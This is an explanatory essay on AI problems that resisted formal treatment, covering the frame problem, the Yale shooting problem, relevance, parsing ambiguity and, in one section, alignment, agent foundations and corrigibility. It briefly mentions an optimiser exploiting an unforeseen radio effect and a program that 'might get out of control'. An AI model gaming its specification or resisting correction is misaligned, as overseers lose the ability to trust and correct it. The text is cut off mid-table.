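# AI problems that resisted formal treatment and yielded to learned systems, and whether alignment is like them

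## What does it mean to sidestep a problem that resisted formal treatment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things people use their minds for, such as seeing, talking and planning. Its founders met for a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, and over the next few decades many researchers worked on logic-based AI. In this approach, the programmer writes facts and rules in a formal language, and the program derives what to do from them, much as a mathematician derives a theorem from axioms. For example, if block B is on block A, the programmer writes On(B, A) and adds rules about what happens when a robot lifts a block. The program then works out a plan.

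The early results were good. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (Gryz, 2013) describes a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that proved most of the theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. By 1965 Simon was predicting that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. But researchers had tested most of their methods in "microworlds", artificial settings with a few objects and a few possible actions, and the methods did not scale up to tasks like holding a conversation or shopping for groceries.

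Most AI today works another way. To program a computer in the logicians' style to recognise a cat in a photograph, someone has to define a cat in terms the computer can check. A list such as four legs, fur, whiskers and pointed ears fails, because some cats have three legs, sphynx cats have almost no fur, a sleeping cat may show no legs, and a fox has everything on the list. A biologist can define the species by its ancestry, but ancestry does not show in a photograph. The computer has only a grid of numbers for the colour of each point, so "leg" and "ear" would also need definitions in terms of those numbers, and nobody has written a set of definitions that works.

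A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting it to data or feedback, and it can work without a formal definition. To build one that recognises cats, people label many thousands of photographs "cat" or "not cat". The program is a long formula that turns each photograph into a score, using millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out at random values. When the score doesn't match the label, a training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions with more photographs, the program gives the right label to most photographs it hasn't seen before. Its programmers never specified what an ear is, and the finished parameters don't contain a definition of a cat that anyone can read.

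Engineers sidestep a problem when they produce the behaviour that people wanted a formal solution for, without ever finding the formal solution. Formal treatment here means stating a problem in logic or mathematics precisely enough to derive a solution or prove one correct.

### Three meanings of "formally intractable"

People call a problem formally intractable for quite different reasons, and a learned system does not help equally with all of them.

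Often a problem resists formal treatment because nobody knows an adequate definition of what it involves. Nobody has one for cats, for example, or for common sense, the everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that most adults share and rarely state. Without a definition, the machine has no precise statement of the problem to start from.

In other cases the definition exists but is too big to use. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win from any position, and one could find the answer by drawing a tree of every legal move and reply to the end of every game, then reasoning backwards. Claude Shannon described chess in these terms in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that nobody can build the full tree, but that without the idea of it, it would be hard to justify confidence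 in any practical chess program. The frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged, also began as a problem of size. By Gryz's count, the obvious remedy takes m × n extra axioms for m actions and n changeable facts, so 100 actions and 1,000 facts require 100,000 axioms.

Another kind of hardness can be proved mathematically. The standard example is finding the shortest route through n cities. The cities can come in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), which for 50 cities is about 3 × 10^64, and a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need about 10^48 years. But George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the shortest tour of 49 American cities in 1954, using a method that rules out most orders without checking them. Gryz's conclusion that no computer could solve a 50-city case in our lifetime is therefore true only if the computer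 has to check every order. Theorists have proved that the problem is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method for every possible map would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This is a claim about the worst case, so a method could still do well on nearly all the maps anyone cares about.

Historical problems such as grammar and common sense mostly resisted formal treatment because their definitions were missing or too large. This was fortunate for machine learning, which could not have removed a proof of worst-case hardness, since such a proof holds whatever anyone builds. A missing definition only reflects what people have managed to write down, and labelled examples can replace it as long as people recognize the right answer when they see it, as they can with pictures of cats.

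### Solved, sidestepped, dissolved

People solve a problem when they find the theory they were looking for. They sidestep it when they get the behaviour they wanted without the theory. They dissolve it when it turns out to have come from one way of building machines and disappears once they build them differently.

The labels are easier to define than to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the narrow, technical version of the frame problem as largely solved. *Global Workspace Beats Frame Problem*, a 2010 post on the blog Conscious Entities, reports Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars's point that the original problem arose in systems that could draw conclusions only through formal logic, and that few people still expect such systems to succeed. That sounds more like dissolution. The two descriptions are compatible, because logicians can solve the problem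 for a kind of machine that hardly anyone still builds.

A program trained to recognise cats is better described as sidestepping the problem of defining a cat than as solving it. The program may contain a definition, spread across its millions of parameters in a form that nobody can read. But people wanted a formal solution partly so that they could inspect it and prove things from it, and they can do neither with a definition they cannot find. Sidestepping a problem also leaves gaps that dissolving it does not, because the engineers get the behaviour but still lack an explanation and grounds for trusting the program on pictures unlike any in its training.

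### Performance and guarantee

Whether the debt matters depends on what people need from the system. Performance is how well a system does on average over a stated range of cases. A guarantee is a justified statement that a failure cannot happen, or happens at most at a stated rate, under stated assumptions. In numbers:

Performance: the program labels 9,990 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, or 99.9%.

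Guarantee: the program mislabels at most 1 photograph in 1,000,000, from any source that meets the stated assumptions.

The 99.9% program should make about 1,000 mistakes a day on a million daily photographs, which is fine for sorting holiday pictures. But that figure holds only if the new photographs resemble the test ones. Suppose the test set had just ten photographs taken at night, and the program got exactly those ten wrong. In a garden camera that takes half its pictures after dark, the same program may be wrong about half the time. This difference between the cases in training or testing and the cases in use is called distribution shift, and average accuracy doesn't reveal it. A guarantee can also fail if its assumptions are false, but at least someone has had to write those assumptions down.

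Worst-case hardness is much more of an obstacle to guarantees than to performance. A route planner that nearly always finds a short route is useful today, even though nobody can promise that it will quickly find the shortest one on every map.

### Alignment and agent foundations

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, though definitions differ. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, want highly capable systems to produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". Soares and Fallenstein reserve "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is a different standard because creators can want harmful things. Under either definition, the problem looks much like recognizing a cat. Nobody has written down what people want in terms a machine could check, although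 people can often tell when they haven't got it.

Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical theories of reasoning, decision and goals for idealised agents. It was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that made it its focus from 2013 and whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was among the first to work on alignment. Soares and Fallenstein wrote its agenda and took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon's tree of possible moves was the concept Poe lacked. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for general intelligence by stating exactly what problem an intelligent agent is solving before anyone has a practical machine that solves it.

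One of their open questions was how a machine should predict a world that it is part of. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction describes an ideal predictor, outside the world it predicts, that watches a stream of bits and weighs every computable explanation of them, favouring the simple ones. Nobody had a comparable theory for a real machine, which runs on part of the world it predicts and changes that world by acting.

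They wanted theory first because good behaviour in tests is too little to go on when a mistake could be catastrophic. They cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who had a computer search for a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced this design.

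Soares and Fallenstein thought beneficial behaviour was so hard to specify that a machine would have to learn what to value. They wanted to formalise the reasoning of the agent that does the learning, so agent foundations is not an attempt to define ethics in the way one might try to define a cat.

Supporters also differed over what a finished theory should do. Rice and Manheim distinguish two of these aims. The more modest is a theory good enough to build, from the ground up, one AI system whose actions people can understand and predict to their satisfaction. The other is a theory that would let people do the same for every AI system anyone builds. If advanced AI still comes from training on data, as it does now, the more modest theory would help only if developers abandoned their own designs for the one it describes.

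MIRI came to judge its formal programme unsuccessful. Its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that its main research project had "largely failed". In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and turned mainly to policy and public communication. People disagree about what the formal programme's failure shows.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two projects. The one that "largely failed" by 2020 began in 2017, was mostly unpublished, and sought foundations for AI that would not rely on the kind of training described above for the cat program. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, could not say whether the problem was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Agent foundations, the other project, continued until mid-2024, when MIRI parted ways with the team, explaining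 that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team. MIRI doubted that agent foundations would produce significant results soon enough, but it did not conclude that the theory cannot exist, although Soares and Yudkowsky do believe that people should enhance their own intelligence before attempting alignment at all.

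The argument over what to infer from failed attempts has centred on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to be corrected, changed or shut down by the people responsible for it. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important [IABIED Resources]*, recalls that MIRI made a "pretty concerted attempt" at the problem with some quite smart people, and reasons that it is presumably hard if they got nowhere. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of MIRI's worries, had already rejected that inference in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, so its failure at this one is "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many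 of them from similar starting assumptions.

Another objection is that some of MIRI's difficulty may have come from its own formalism. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one reader points out that MIRI's paper on corrigibility considered only agents that act as if they maximise expected utility, always choosing the action with the best average outcome by some fixed scoring. If useful machines need not be like that, some of the difficulty might disappear. A second reader replies that dropping the assumption probably makes the problem harder, because the designer then has even less to build on.

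Christiano's point about effort seems right. There is much more evidence for the logicians' failure to formalise common sense than for MIRI's failure. Gryz counts dozens, if not hundreds, of papers on the frame problem alone, and one project to write common sense down by hand had as many as 30 people entering facts at once. Yet that failure did little to hold AI back, because learned systems came to supply much of the behaviour without a formal account. MIRI's failure involved far fewer people over fewer years, but it could still turn out to be more serious if alignment needs guarantees, since recognising cats needed only performance.

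## What was the frame problem, and did logic ever solve it?

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving they would work. He and Patrick Hayes developed a notation for such proofs, the situation calculus, in which a "situation" is the state of the world at a moment and each action turns one situation into another. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried to prove that a person could look up a number in the telephone book, dial it and get into conversation. The proof failed because their premises allowed the caller's telephone to vanish, or the other person to go out, during the lookup. They added a premise to exclude this, admitted that it was "quite ad hoc", and named the difficulty the frame problem.

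Later writers usually explain it with painting and moving. Suppose box A is red and stands in the house, and the programmer has written one "effect axiom" for each action:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Someone paints A blue and then moves it to the garden. Obviously there is now a blue box in the garden, but the program can prove only that A is in the garden. A conclusion follows logically only if it is true in every possible world where the premises are true, and both of these axioms are true in a world where boxes turn green whenever anyone moves them. The obvious remedy, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, is to add "frame axioms" for what each action leaves alone:

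- If x has colour c before Move(x, p), it has colour c afterwards.
- If x is at position p before Paint(x, c), it is at position p afterwards.

Now the program can prove that the box is blue. (Frame axioms cover what an action does leave alone. What a machine ought to leave alone is a separate question, the side-effects problem in alignment.)

The problem is again the number of frame axioms. With 100 actions and 200 properties there are 20,000 pairings. If each action changes two properties, effect axioms cover 200 pairings and the other 19,800 need frame axioms. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the total about twice as high, because each unchanged property needs separate axioms for staying true and staying false. Most of these axioms would be absurd to have to write down. In Brachman and Levesque's examples, the programmer has to state that an object keeps its colour when someone opens a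 door, uses the phone or elects a new Prime Minister of Canada.

### Why one general rule was not enough

Logicians call the rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them the common sense law of inertia. The word "unless" makes it hard to replace all 19,800 rules with this one in classical logic. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never takes a conclusion away. Suppose the program has used the law to prove that A is still blue after the move, and the programmer then adds that the move ended in a pot of yellow paint. A person would drop the old conclusion, but in classical logic it remains, alongside a new one that contradicts it. To prevent this, the programmer would have to write paint pots and every other possible exception into the rule beforehand.

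McCarthy and Hayes had already suggested a way round this. A program could infer what "normally" happens, as long as none of its information contradicted the inference. They warned that the idea might prove useless, but by about 1980 researchers had built several logics on it. These logics are called nonmonotonic because new information can make a program withdraw a conclusion.

McCarthy's version was circumscription. The programmer introduces a special word, "abnormal", and one general rule that a fact true before an event stays true afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. The programmer also lists the known exceptions. For example, a box's old colour is abnormal with respect to painting the box a new one. A further axiom then makes the set of abnormalities as small as the other axioms permit.

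A model is a complete way for things to go in which all the axioms are true. A model is minimal, meaning its set of abnormalities is "as small as permitted", if no other model's abnormalities are a proper subset of its own. The program may conclude whatever is true in every minimal model.

McCarthy tried this on toy blocks that a robot could move and paint. He hoped that a moved block would keep its colour in every minimal model, but it doesn't. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that McCarthy's axioms also have minimal models in which things change for no reason, and that two researchers at Yale showed why with a much simpler story.

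### A gun that unloads itself

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, asked what a program should conclude about a man who is alive when someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots him. A longer paper followed in 1987, and the example became famous as the Yale shooting problem, with a victim named Fred. It needs four axioms:

1. Fred is alive at the start.
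2. After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting.
4. Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event survives the event.

No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But the axioms allow something else.

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded when the shot comes, axiom 3 makes Fred's being alive abnormal. If it isn't, then the fact that it was loaded did not survive the wait, and that is abnormal too. This leaves two minimal models, with one abnormality each:

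| | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Fred is alive | Fred is alive |
| After loading | Fred is alive, gun loaded | Fred is alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred is alive, gun loaded | Fred is alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred is dead | Fred is alive |
| Abnormality | Fred's being alive, when someone shoots | The gun's being loaded, when someone waits |

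Reasoning forwards in time gives the intended model. The gun is loaded, and waiting normally changes nothing, so the gun is still loaded and the shot kills Fred. Reasoning backwards gives the unwanted model. People normally stay alive, so we assume that Fred survives the shot, which means the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. Neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models count as minimal. The program may conclude only what is true in both, so it cannot determine whether Fred is alive after the shot.

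Hanks and McDermott got the same result in the default logic of Raymond Reiter, a logician at Toronto, and in a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped to design. They saw that people prefer the model in which the abnormality comes as late as possible. Yoav Shoham built a logic around that preference, and Vladimir Lifschitz adapted circumscription to express it. Hanks and McDermott objected that someone had to work out the right answer by thinking about time, and only then find an axiom to match it, so such axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations".

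Preferring late abnormalities also goes wrong in other stories. Vo and Foo (2011), in *Reasoning about Action*, discuss Henry Kautz's stolen car puzzle, in which someone parks a car and returns to find it gone. A program that puts every abnormality as late as possible must conclude that the car was stolen just before the owner returned.

### Reiter's axiom

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs no nonmonotonic logic at all. It combines ideas from Edwin Pednault, Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert, and it asks the programmer for a complete list of the things that can change each property. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, restate it with an example about breaking things. The same recipe gives this "successor state axiom" for colour:

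Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ [Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d (a = Paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c)]

Here s is a situation, a is any action that is possible in s, and do(a, s) is the situation after the action. The double arrow means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬∃d means "there is no d such that". In English, object x has colour c after an action if and only if one of these is true:

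- The action was painting x that colour.
- x already had that colour, and the action was not painting x a different one.

The axiom gives the right answer for box A. When someone paints A blue, the part before "or" is true, so A is blue. A also stops being red, because it was painted a different colour. Then someone moves A to the garden. Moving is not painting, but the programmer has to state this too, with an axiom that actions with different names are different actions. The part before "or" is now false, so the colour depends on the part after it. A was blue and nobody has painted it since, so it is still blue.

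This approach needs fewer axioms because the letter a stands for any action. The axiom covers moving boxes and opening doors without mentioning either. For 200 properties and 100 actions, the programmer needs one such axiom per property, plus one per action to state when the action is possible. That makes about 300 axioms, compared with nearly 20,000 frame axioms. When a new action is added, the programmer has to rewrite the colour axiom only if the action affects colour, as bleaching does.

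Reiter's title called this a simple solution "(sometimes)". It assumes that the axiom lists every cause of a change. "If and only if" rules out every cause of colour change except painting, so if sunlight also fades boxes, the program will still prove that a blue box left in the garden for ten years is as blue as before. Nonmonotonic logics were meant to let a program infer that there is no cause when none is known, and retract the inference if necessary. In Reiter's solution the programmer makes that inference once, while writing the axiom, and the program cannot retract it.

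Stating what stays the same is also different from working it out efficiently. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the problem of representation, but not the "inferential" problem. After each action, a program that uses them may have to go through all 200 properties to find that 198 haven't changed. Most symbolic AI programs avoided this with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, in which the program updates only the database entries that the action affects.

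Nonmonotonic logic recovered as well. In 1980 Reiter had proposed a rule, which he called the frame default, for assuming that a fact true now will still be true after an action, as long as that assumption is consistent. Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested this rule. They tested a translation of McCarthy's abnormalities into default logic instead. The frame default turned out to work if the programmer also writes the effects of actions as one-way rules. A program can then infer that Fred is dead after the shot if it knows the gun was loaded, but it can't infer that the gun was unloaded if it knows Fred is alive. Vo and Foo object that people sometimes need to reason backwards. Someone who sees Fred walking about after the shot should suspect that the gun was empty.

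### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

A completeness assumption is easy to satisfy for paint but much harder when one change brings about others, which is the ramification problem. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, and there is a spoon in the cup. If the successor state axiom for position mentions only the object the robot moved, the program will prove that the spoon is still in the cupboard. The programmer would like to add a general law that whatever is in a container goes where the container goes. But such a law implies further effects of actions, so the list of causes in the position axiom is no longer complete. Bacchus and colleagues assume that there are no such laws. Fangzhen Lin and Reiter later extended the method to cover some of them.

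Uncertain outcomes caused less trouble, although *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996) lists them among the limits of Reiter's approach. A robot that tries to roll forward 0.7 metres may roll 0.8 instead. Bacchus and colleagues treat "try to advance 0.7 metres" as a set of exact actions, one for each distance the robot might travel, and apply an ordinary successor state axiom to each.

The qualification problem is worse, because the conditions that must hold for an action to work seem endless. McCarthy and Hayes noticed this in their telephone example. The page with the number might be missing, the caller might be blind, someone might have inked out the entry, the company might have printed it wrong, or the other person might have fallen ill. They could exclude each of these in the axioms, but they could always think of more. McCarthy named the problem in 1977. Vo and Foo's examples include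 a blocked tailpipe, which stops a car from starting, and a bullet-proof jacket, which would save Fred from the shot. They point out that one cannot handle the jacket by treating the shot as impossible, since the gun still makes a loud noise and uses up its bullet.

The qualification problem does require a program to withdraw conclusions. It should conclude that the car will start, then withdraw that conclusion when it learns about the tailpipe. Monotonic logic doesn't allow this, so Reiter's solution can't simply be extended to cover it. Vo and Foo describe such solutions as resting on two kinds of omniscience: the actions always succeed, and the reasoner knows everything that could change anything. McCarthy had conjectured that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem. If so, logicians solved only an easy part of the larger problem. In *On Action Theory Change*,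 Varzinczak (2014) still declined to assume any solution to the qualification problem, citing its widely acknowledged difficulty.

Critics hold that logic solved the frame problem only for closed toy domains. In a world of blocks, the programmer knows every cause and precondition because the programmer made them up.

Logical approaches to the frame problem were used on more than toy problems. By 2001 programmers had used a version of the frame default in the RCS Advisor, a logic program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the craft in space. The program checked whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts had failed. According to Lifschitz, its designers chose the frame default because it could handle indirect effects: flipping a switch changes the state of the switch, and everything else follows from rules about how the system works. Bacchus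 and colleagues mention a mail-delivery program, written in a language based on Reiter's theory, that ran on two kinds of robot.

It is fair to call the shuttle "closed," though. It is complicated, but engineers designed it and could look up what every wire was for, whereas nobody has a description that complete of a kitchen with a child in it.

One response is to stop requiring that the axioms be true. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, observes that in real settings frame axioms "are not strictly true" but are still useful approximations, and that a machine might learn to use them from examples. He adopts Leslie Valiant's framework, in which a rule only has to hold with a certain probability. In the worst case the errors add up, so a conclusion that depends on ten rules, each wrong in at most 1% of cases, is wrong in at most 10%. McCarthy and Hayes had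 wanted a proof that the plan would succeed, but this kind of proof only limits how often it fails, and only for cases drawn from the same source as the examples.

### McDermott's change of mind

McDermott gave up on the logical programme in 1987, four years before Reiter's solution appeared. His paper "A Critique of Pure Reason" caused a stir because he had been one of the programme's leading figures. It attacked a plan, promoted by Hayes, to write down in logic what everyone knows about the physical world and work out later how a program would use it. The plan makes sense only if a lot of thinking is deduction, but "unfortunately," McDermott wrote, "very few interesting inferences are deductions." One of his examples of an inference that isn't a deduction was working out from an empty soda cup what had happened to the soda.

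Logicists had written replies before McDermott's paper was published. Two of them, both from 1986, are notes in McCarthy's computer files. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* replaces the question of which inferences are deductions with the question of which ones a machine could usefully make by deduction. Someone who has never studied geometry can see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, but this became a deduction only after people had worked out deductive geometry. The note predicts the same slow progress for everyday physics. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* reports that McCarthy's group had produced two new formalisms that dealt with Fred's death since McDermott wrote. It concedes that logicians still had serious unsolved problems even with toy worlds, but insists that the only way to beat the logicians was to find a much better method that "isn't just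 logic in disguise".

Other readers thought McDermott had been too gentle. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but hopes somebody will find a flaw in the reasoning. Doyle (1987), who had designed a nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, largely agreed with him in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, began by comparing McDermott to disillusioned Communists who become fiercer anti-Communists than born conservatives, then conceded that he was too reasonable to be quite like them.

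Reiter's axiom is a very good way to deduce what an action leaves unchanged, but it does not answer McDermott's complaint that deduction is a small part of thinking. The soda cup example supports him, since several stories could explain an empty cup and none of them can be deduced from it. The logicists were right that he had no replacement to offer in 1987. Learning later became the replacement, but it met only part of their challenge. They had also wanted a method that expressed knowledge in a form people could communicate, and learned systems don't do that.

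### How does anyone know what is relevant?

By this time philosophers had borrowed the phrase "frame problem" for a larger problem. Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay "Cognitive Wheels" tells a story about a robot called R1 whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb destroys it. The designers build a successor, R1D1, that deduces the consequences of its actions before it acts. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the room's walls when its time runs out and the bomb explodes. The designers then build R2D1, which sorts the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, ignoring thousands of consequences that it has found to be irrelevant,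 until the bomb goes off.

An engineer can answer much of this. R1 has a ramification problem, and a rule that a wagon's load travels with the wagon would have saved it. R1D1 and R2D1 waste their time on facts that a sleeping-dog program would ignore. But the sleeping-dog strategy works only if the programmer has already decided which facts an action disturbs, and in R1's case nobody thought to include the bomb's position among them. Each repair deals with one accident, whereas Dennett was asking how a robot could avoid accidents that its designers had not foreseen, as people often do.

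Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, thought computation as anyone then understood it could not do this. He argued that anything a person knows may turn out to bear on anything else. A news report about lead in pottery glazes, for example, is relevant to making tea. If so, nobody can specify in advance which facts a robot should consider, and the robot faces what he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

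The best reply to Hamlet's problem, which is when to stop thinking, is that people don't solve it either. They often stop too soon and miss things, as beginners at chess do, and a robot that stopped at a sensible point would be no less rational than they are. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where the sensible point is, which was his question. His answer is fair as a demand for a theory but much weaker as a prediction about machines, because a machine could stop at roughly the right point without anyone having a theory of where that is.

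Speed alone doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a search engine, which can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second. A program can therefore have quick access to everything it knows, but Fodor wanted an explanation of how it would determine that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

Fodor also attacked the law of inertia with a deliberately silly definition. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe, and it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. Logicians can state the effect of the switch in a single line, so fridgeons don't undermine Reiter's solution. But they do show that the law of inertia holds only for a sensible choice of properties, such as colours and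 positions, and that the programmer makes this choice because no axiom determines it.

Hubert Dreyfus had been making a related argument since the 1960s, which Crease (2019) illustrates in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* with the example of betting on a racehorse. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, thought a programmer could list the factors that matter, such as the horse's age, record and jockey, in a "frame". By this he meant a stock description of a type of situation, which is unrelated to frame axioms. Dreyfus replied that on some days what matters is the horse's allergies, the state of the track or the jockey's mood. A programmer could add a rule for recognising those days, but when that rule applies depends on the wider situation, so the program would need another rule to determine that, and so on without end.

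The regress starts only if the program has to recognise every context by applying a further explicit rule. Defenders of classical AI expected to reach a basic level where no further rules were needed. Dreyfus thought they never would, but he agreed that a creature that responded to its situation directly, without first looking up a rule, would avoid the regress. He believed, following Martin Heidegger, that people respond this way. So his argument, if sound, counts against rule-based programs, not machines in general. Still, when Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted to their surroundings without a central store of facts, Dreyfus complained that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they responded only to a few fixed features.

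Logicians took a little over twenty years to solve most of the problem that McCarthy and Hayes had named, for any domain whose causes somebody can list. The common story that the frame problem defeated logic is therefore half wrong. Logicians did not find a general account of relevance, and neither did anyone else. Even without one, engineers can now test whether language models keep track of what an action changes.

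In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes had considered that someone might avoid the philosophy altogether. A programmer could let programs mutate and compete in a demanding environment until intelligence evolved, without understanding how it worked. They thought their own approach would probably succeed sooner. They also thought evolving a program could be dangerous, because nobody would know how it reasoned, and it "might get out of control".

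## How did statistics overtake hand-written grammar in parsing?

Grammar looked easier to formalise than common sense. Schools had taught its rules for centuries, and in the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky showed how to state such rules with mathematical precision. Researchers hoped that a program with the right rules could parse any sentence, or work out its grammatical structure. Other programs would then use the parse to translate the sentence or answer questions.

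The standard notation is the context-free grammar. Each rule lists the parts that one kind of phrase can have, and it applies wherever that kind of phrase occurs. Six rules and a few words make a small grammar of English:

- S → NP VP: a sentence can be a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
- NP → Det N: a noun phrase can be a determiner and a noun, like "the man".
- NP → NP PP: a noun phrase can be a shorter noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, like "the man" and "with the telescope".
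- VP → V NP: a verb phrase can be a verb and a noun phrase, like "saw the man".
- VP → VP PP: a verb phrase can be a shorter verb phrase and a prepositional phrase, like "saw the man" and "with the telescope".
- PP → P NP: a prepositional phrase can be a preposition and a noun phrase, like "with the telescope".

If the word list also makes "I" a noun phrase, these rules allow "I saw the man" and exclude "man the saw I". But they allow two parses of "I saw the man with the telescope". The man has the telescope in the parse that uses NP → NP PP, and I am looking through it in the parse that uses VP → VP PP. The grammar provides no way to choose between them.

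Longer sentences are much worse. "I saw the man with the telescope in the park" has five readings. If the man has the telescope, "in the park" can describe the telescope, the man or the seeing. If I have it, "in the park" can describe only the telescope or the seeing, because otherwise the phrases would cross. Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, worked out how fast the readings multiply:

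| Prepositional phrases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2 | 5 | 14 | 42 |

These are Catalan numbers, which count the ways to bracket a string of items. The k-th Catalan number is C(2k, k) − C(2k, k − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A sentence like this one with n prepositional phrases has as many readings as the (n + 1)-th Catalan number, so four phrases give C(10, 5) − C(10, 4) = 252 − 210 = 42 readings. Church and Patil's parser found 4,862 parses of a sentence with nine prepositional phrases, although none of those phrases could attach to the verb.

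People rarely notice how many readings a sentence can have. Church and Patil proposed that a parser look up the whole family of readings in a table instead of building each one. This saves a lot of time, but the parser still has to choose one.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first full-time researchers on machine translation, thought that no computer could make such choices reliably. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) gives the example of a boy called Little John, who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and a translator working into French has to decide which, because French has different words for them. Any reader picks the playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do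 the same.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had argued that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who know without being told by the story that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. A program that chooses the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

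Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on forever. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the same things in the same circumstances. Fodor raised much the same worry about relevance more than twenty years later.

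Bar-Hillel also warned against what others had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that a program is nearly finished once it resolves most of the ambiguities in a text. He expected the last 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%, and a few per cent never to be resolved. He recommended that people correct the machine's drafts. Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators' work, even for scientific texts.

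Bar-Hillel was right that the sentence requires knowledge about the world, but he wrongly assumed that a machine could get this knowledge only if people wrote it down as facts, along with a program for drawing inferences from them. He also doubted that counting words would help. His longer survey of the field, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section on the "overestimation of statistics".

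### Choosing the likelier parse

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one kind of phrase add up to 1. The probability of a parse is the product of the probabilities of the rules in it, and the program chooses the most probable parse.

Manning and Schütze (2002), in their lecture slides *Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, use nearly the same grammar as above, with invented probabilities:

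| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → NP VP | 1.0 |
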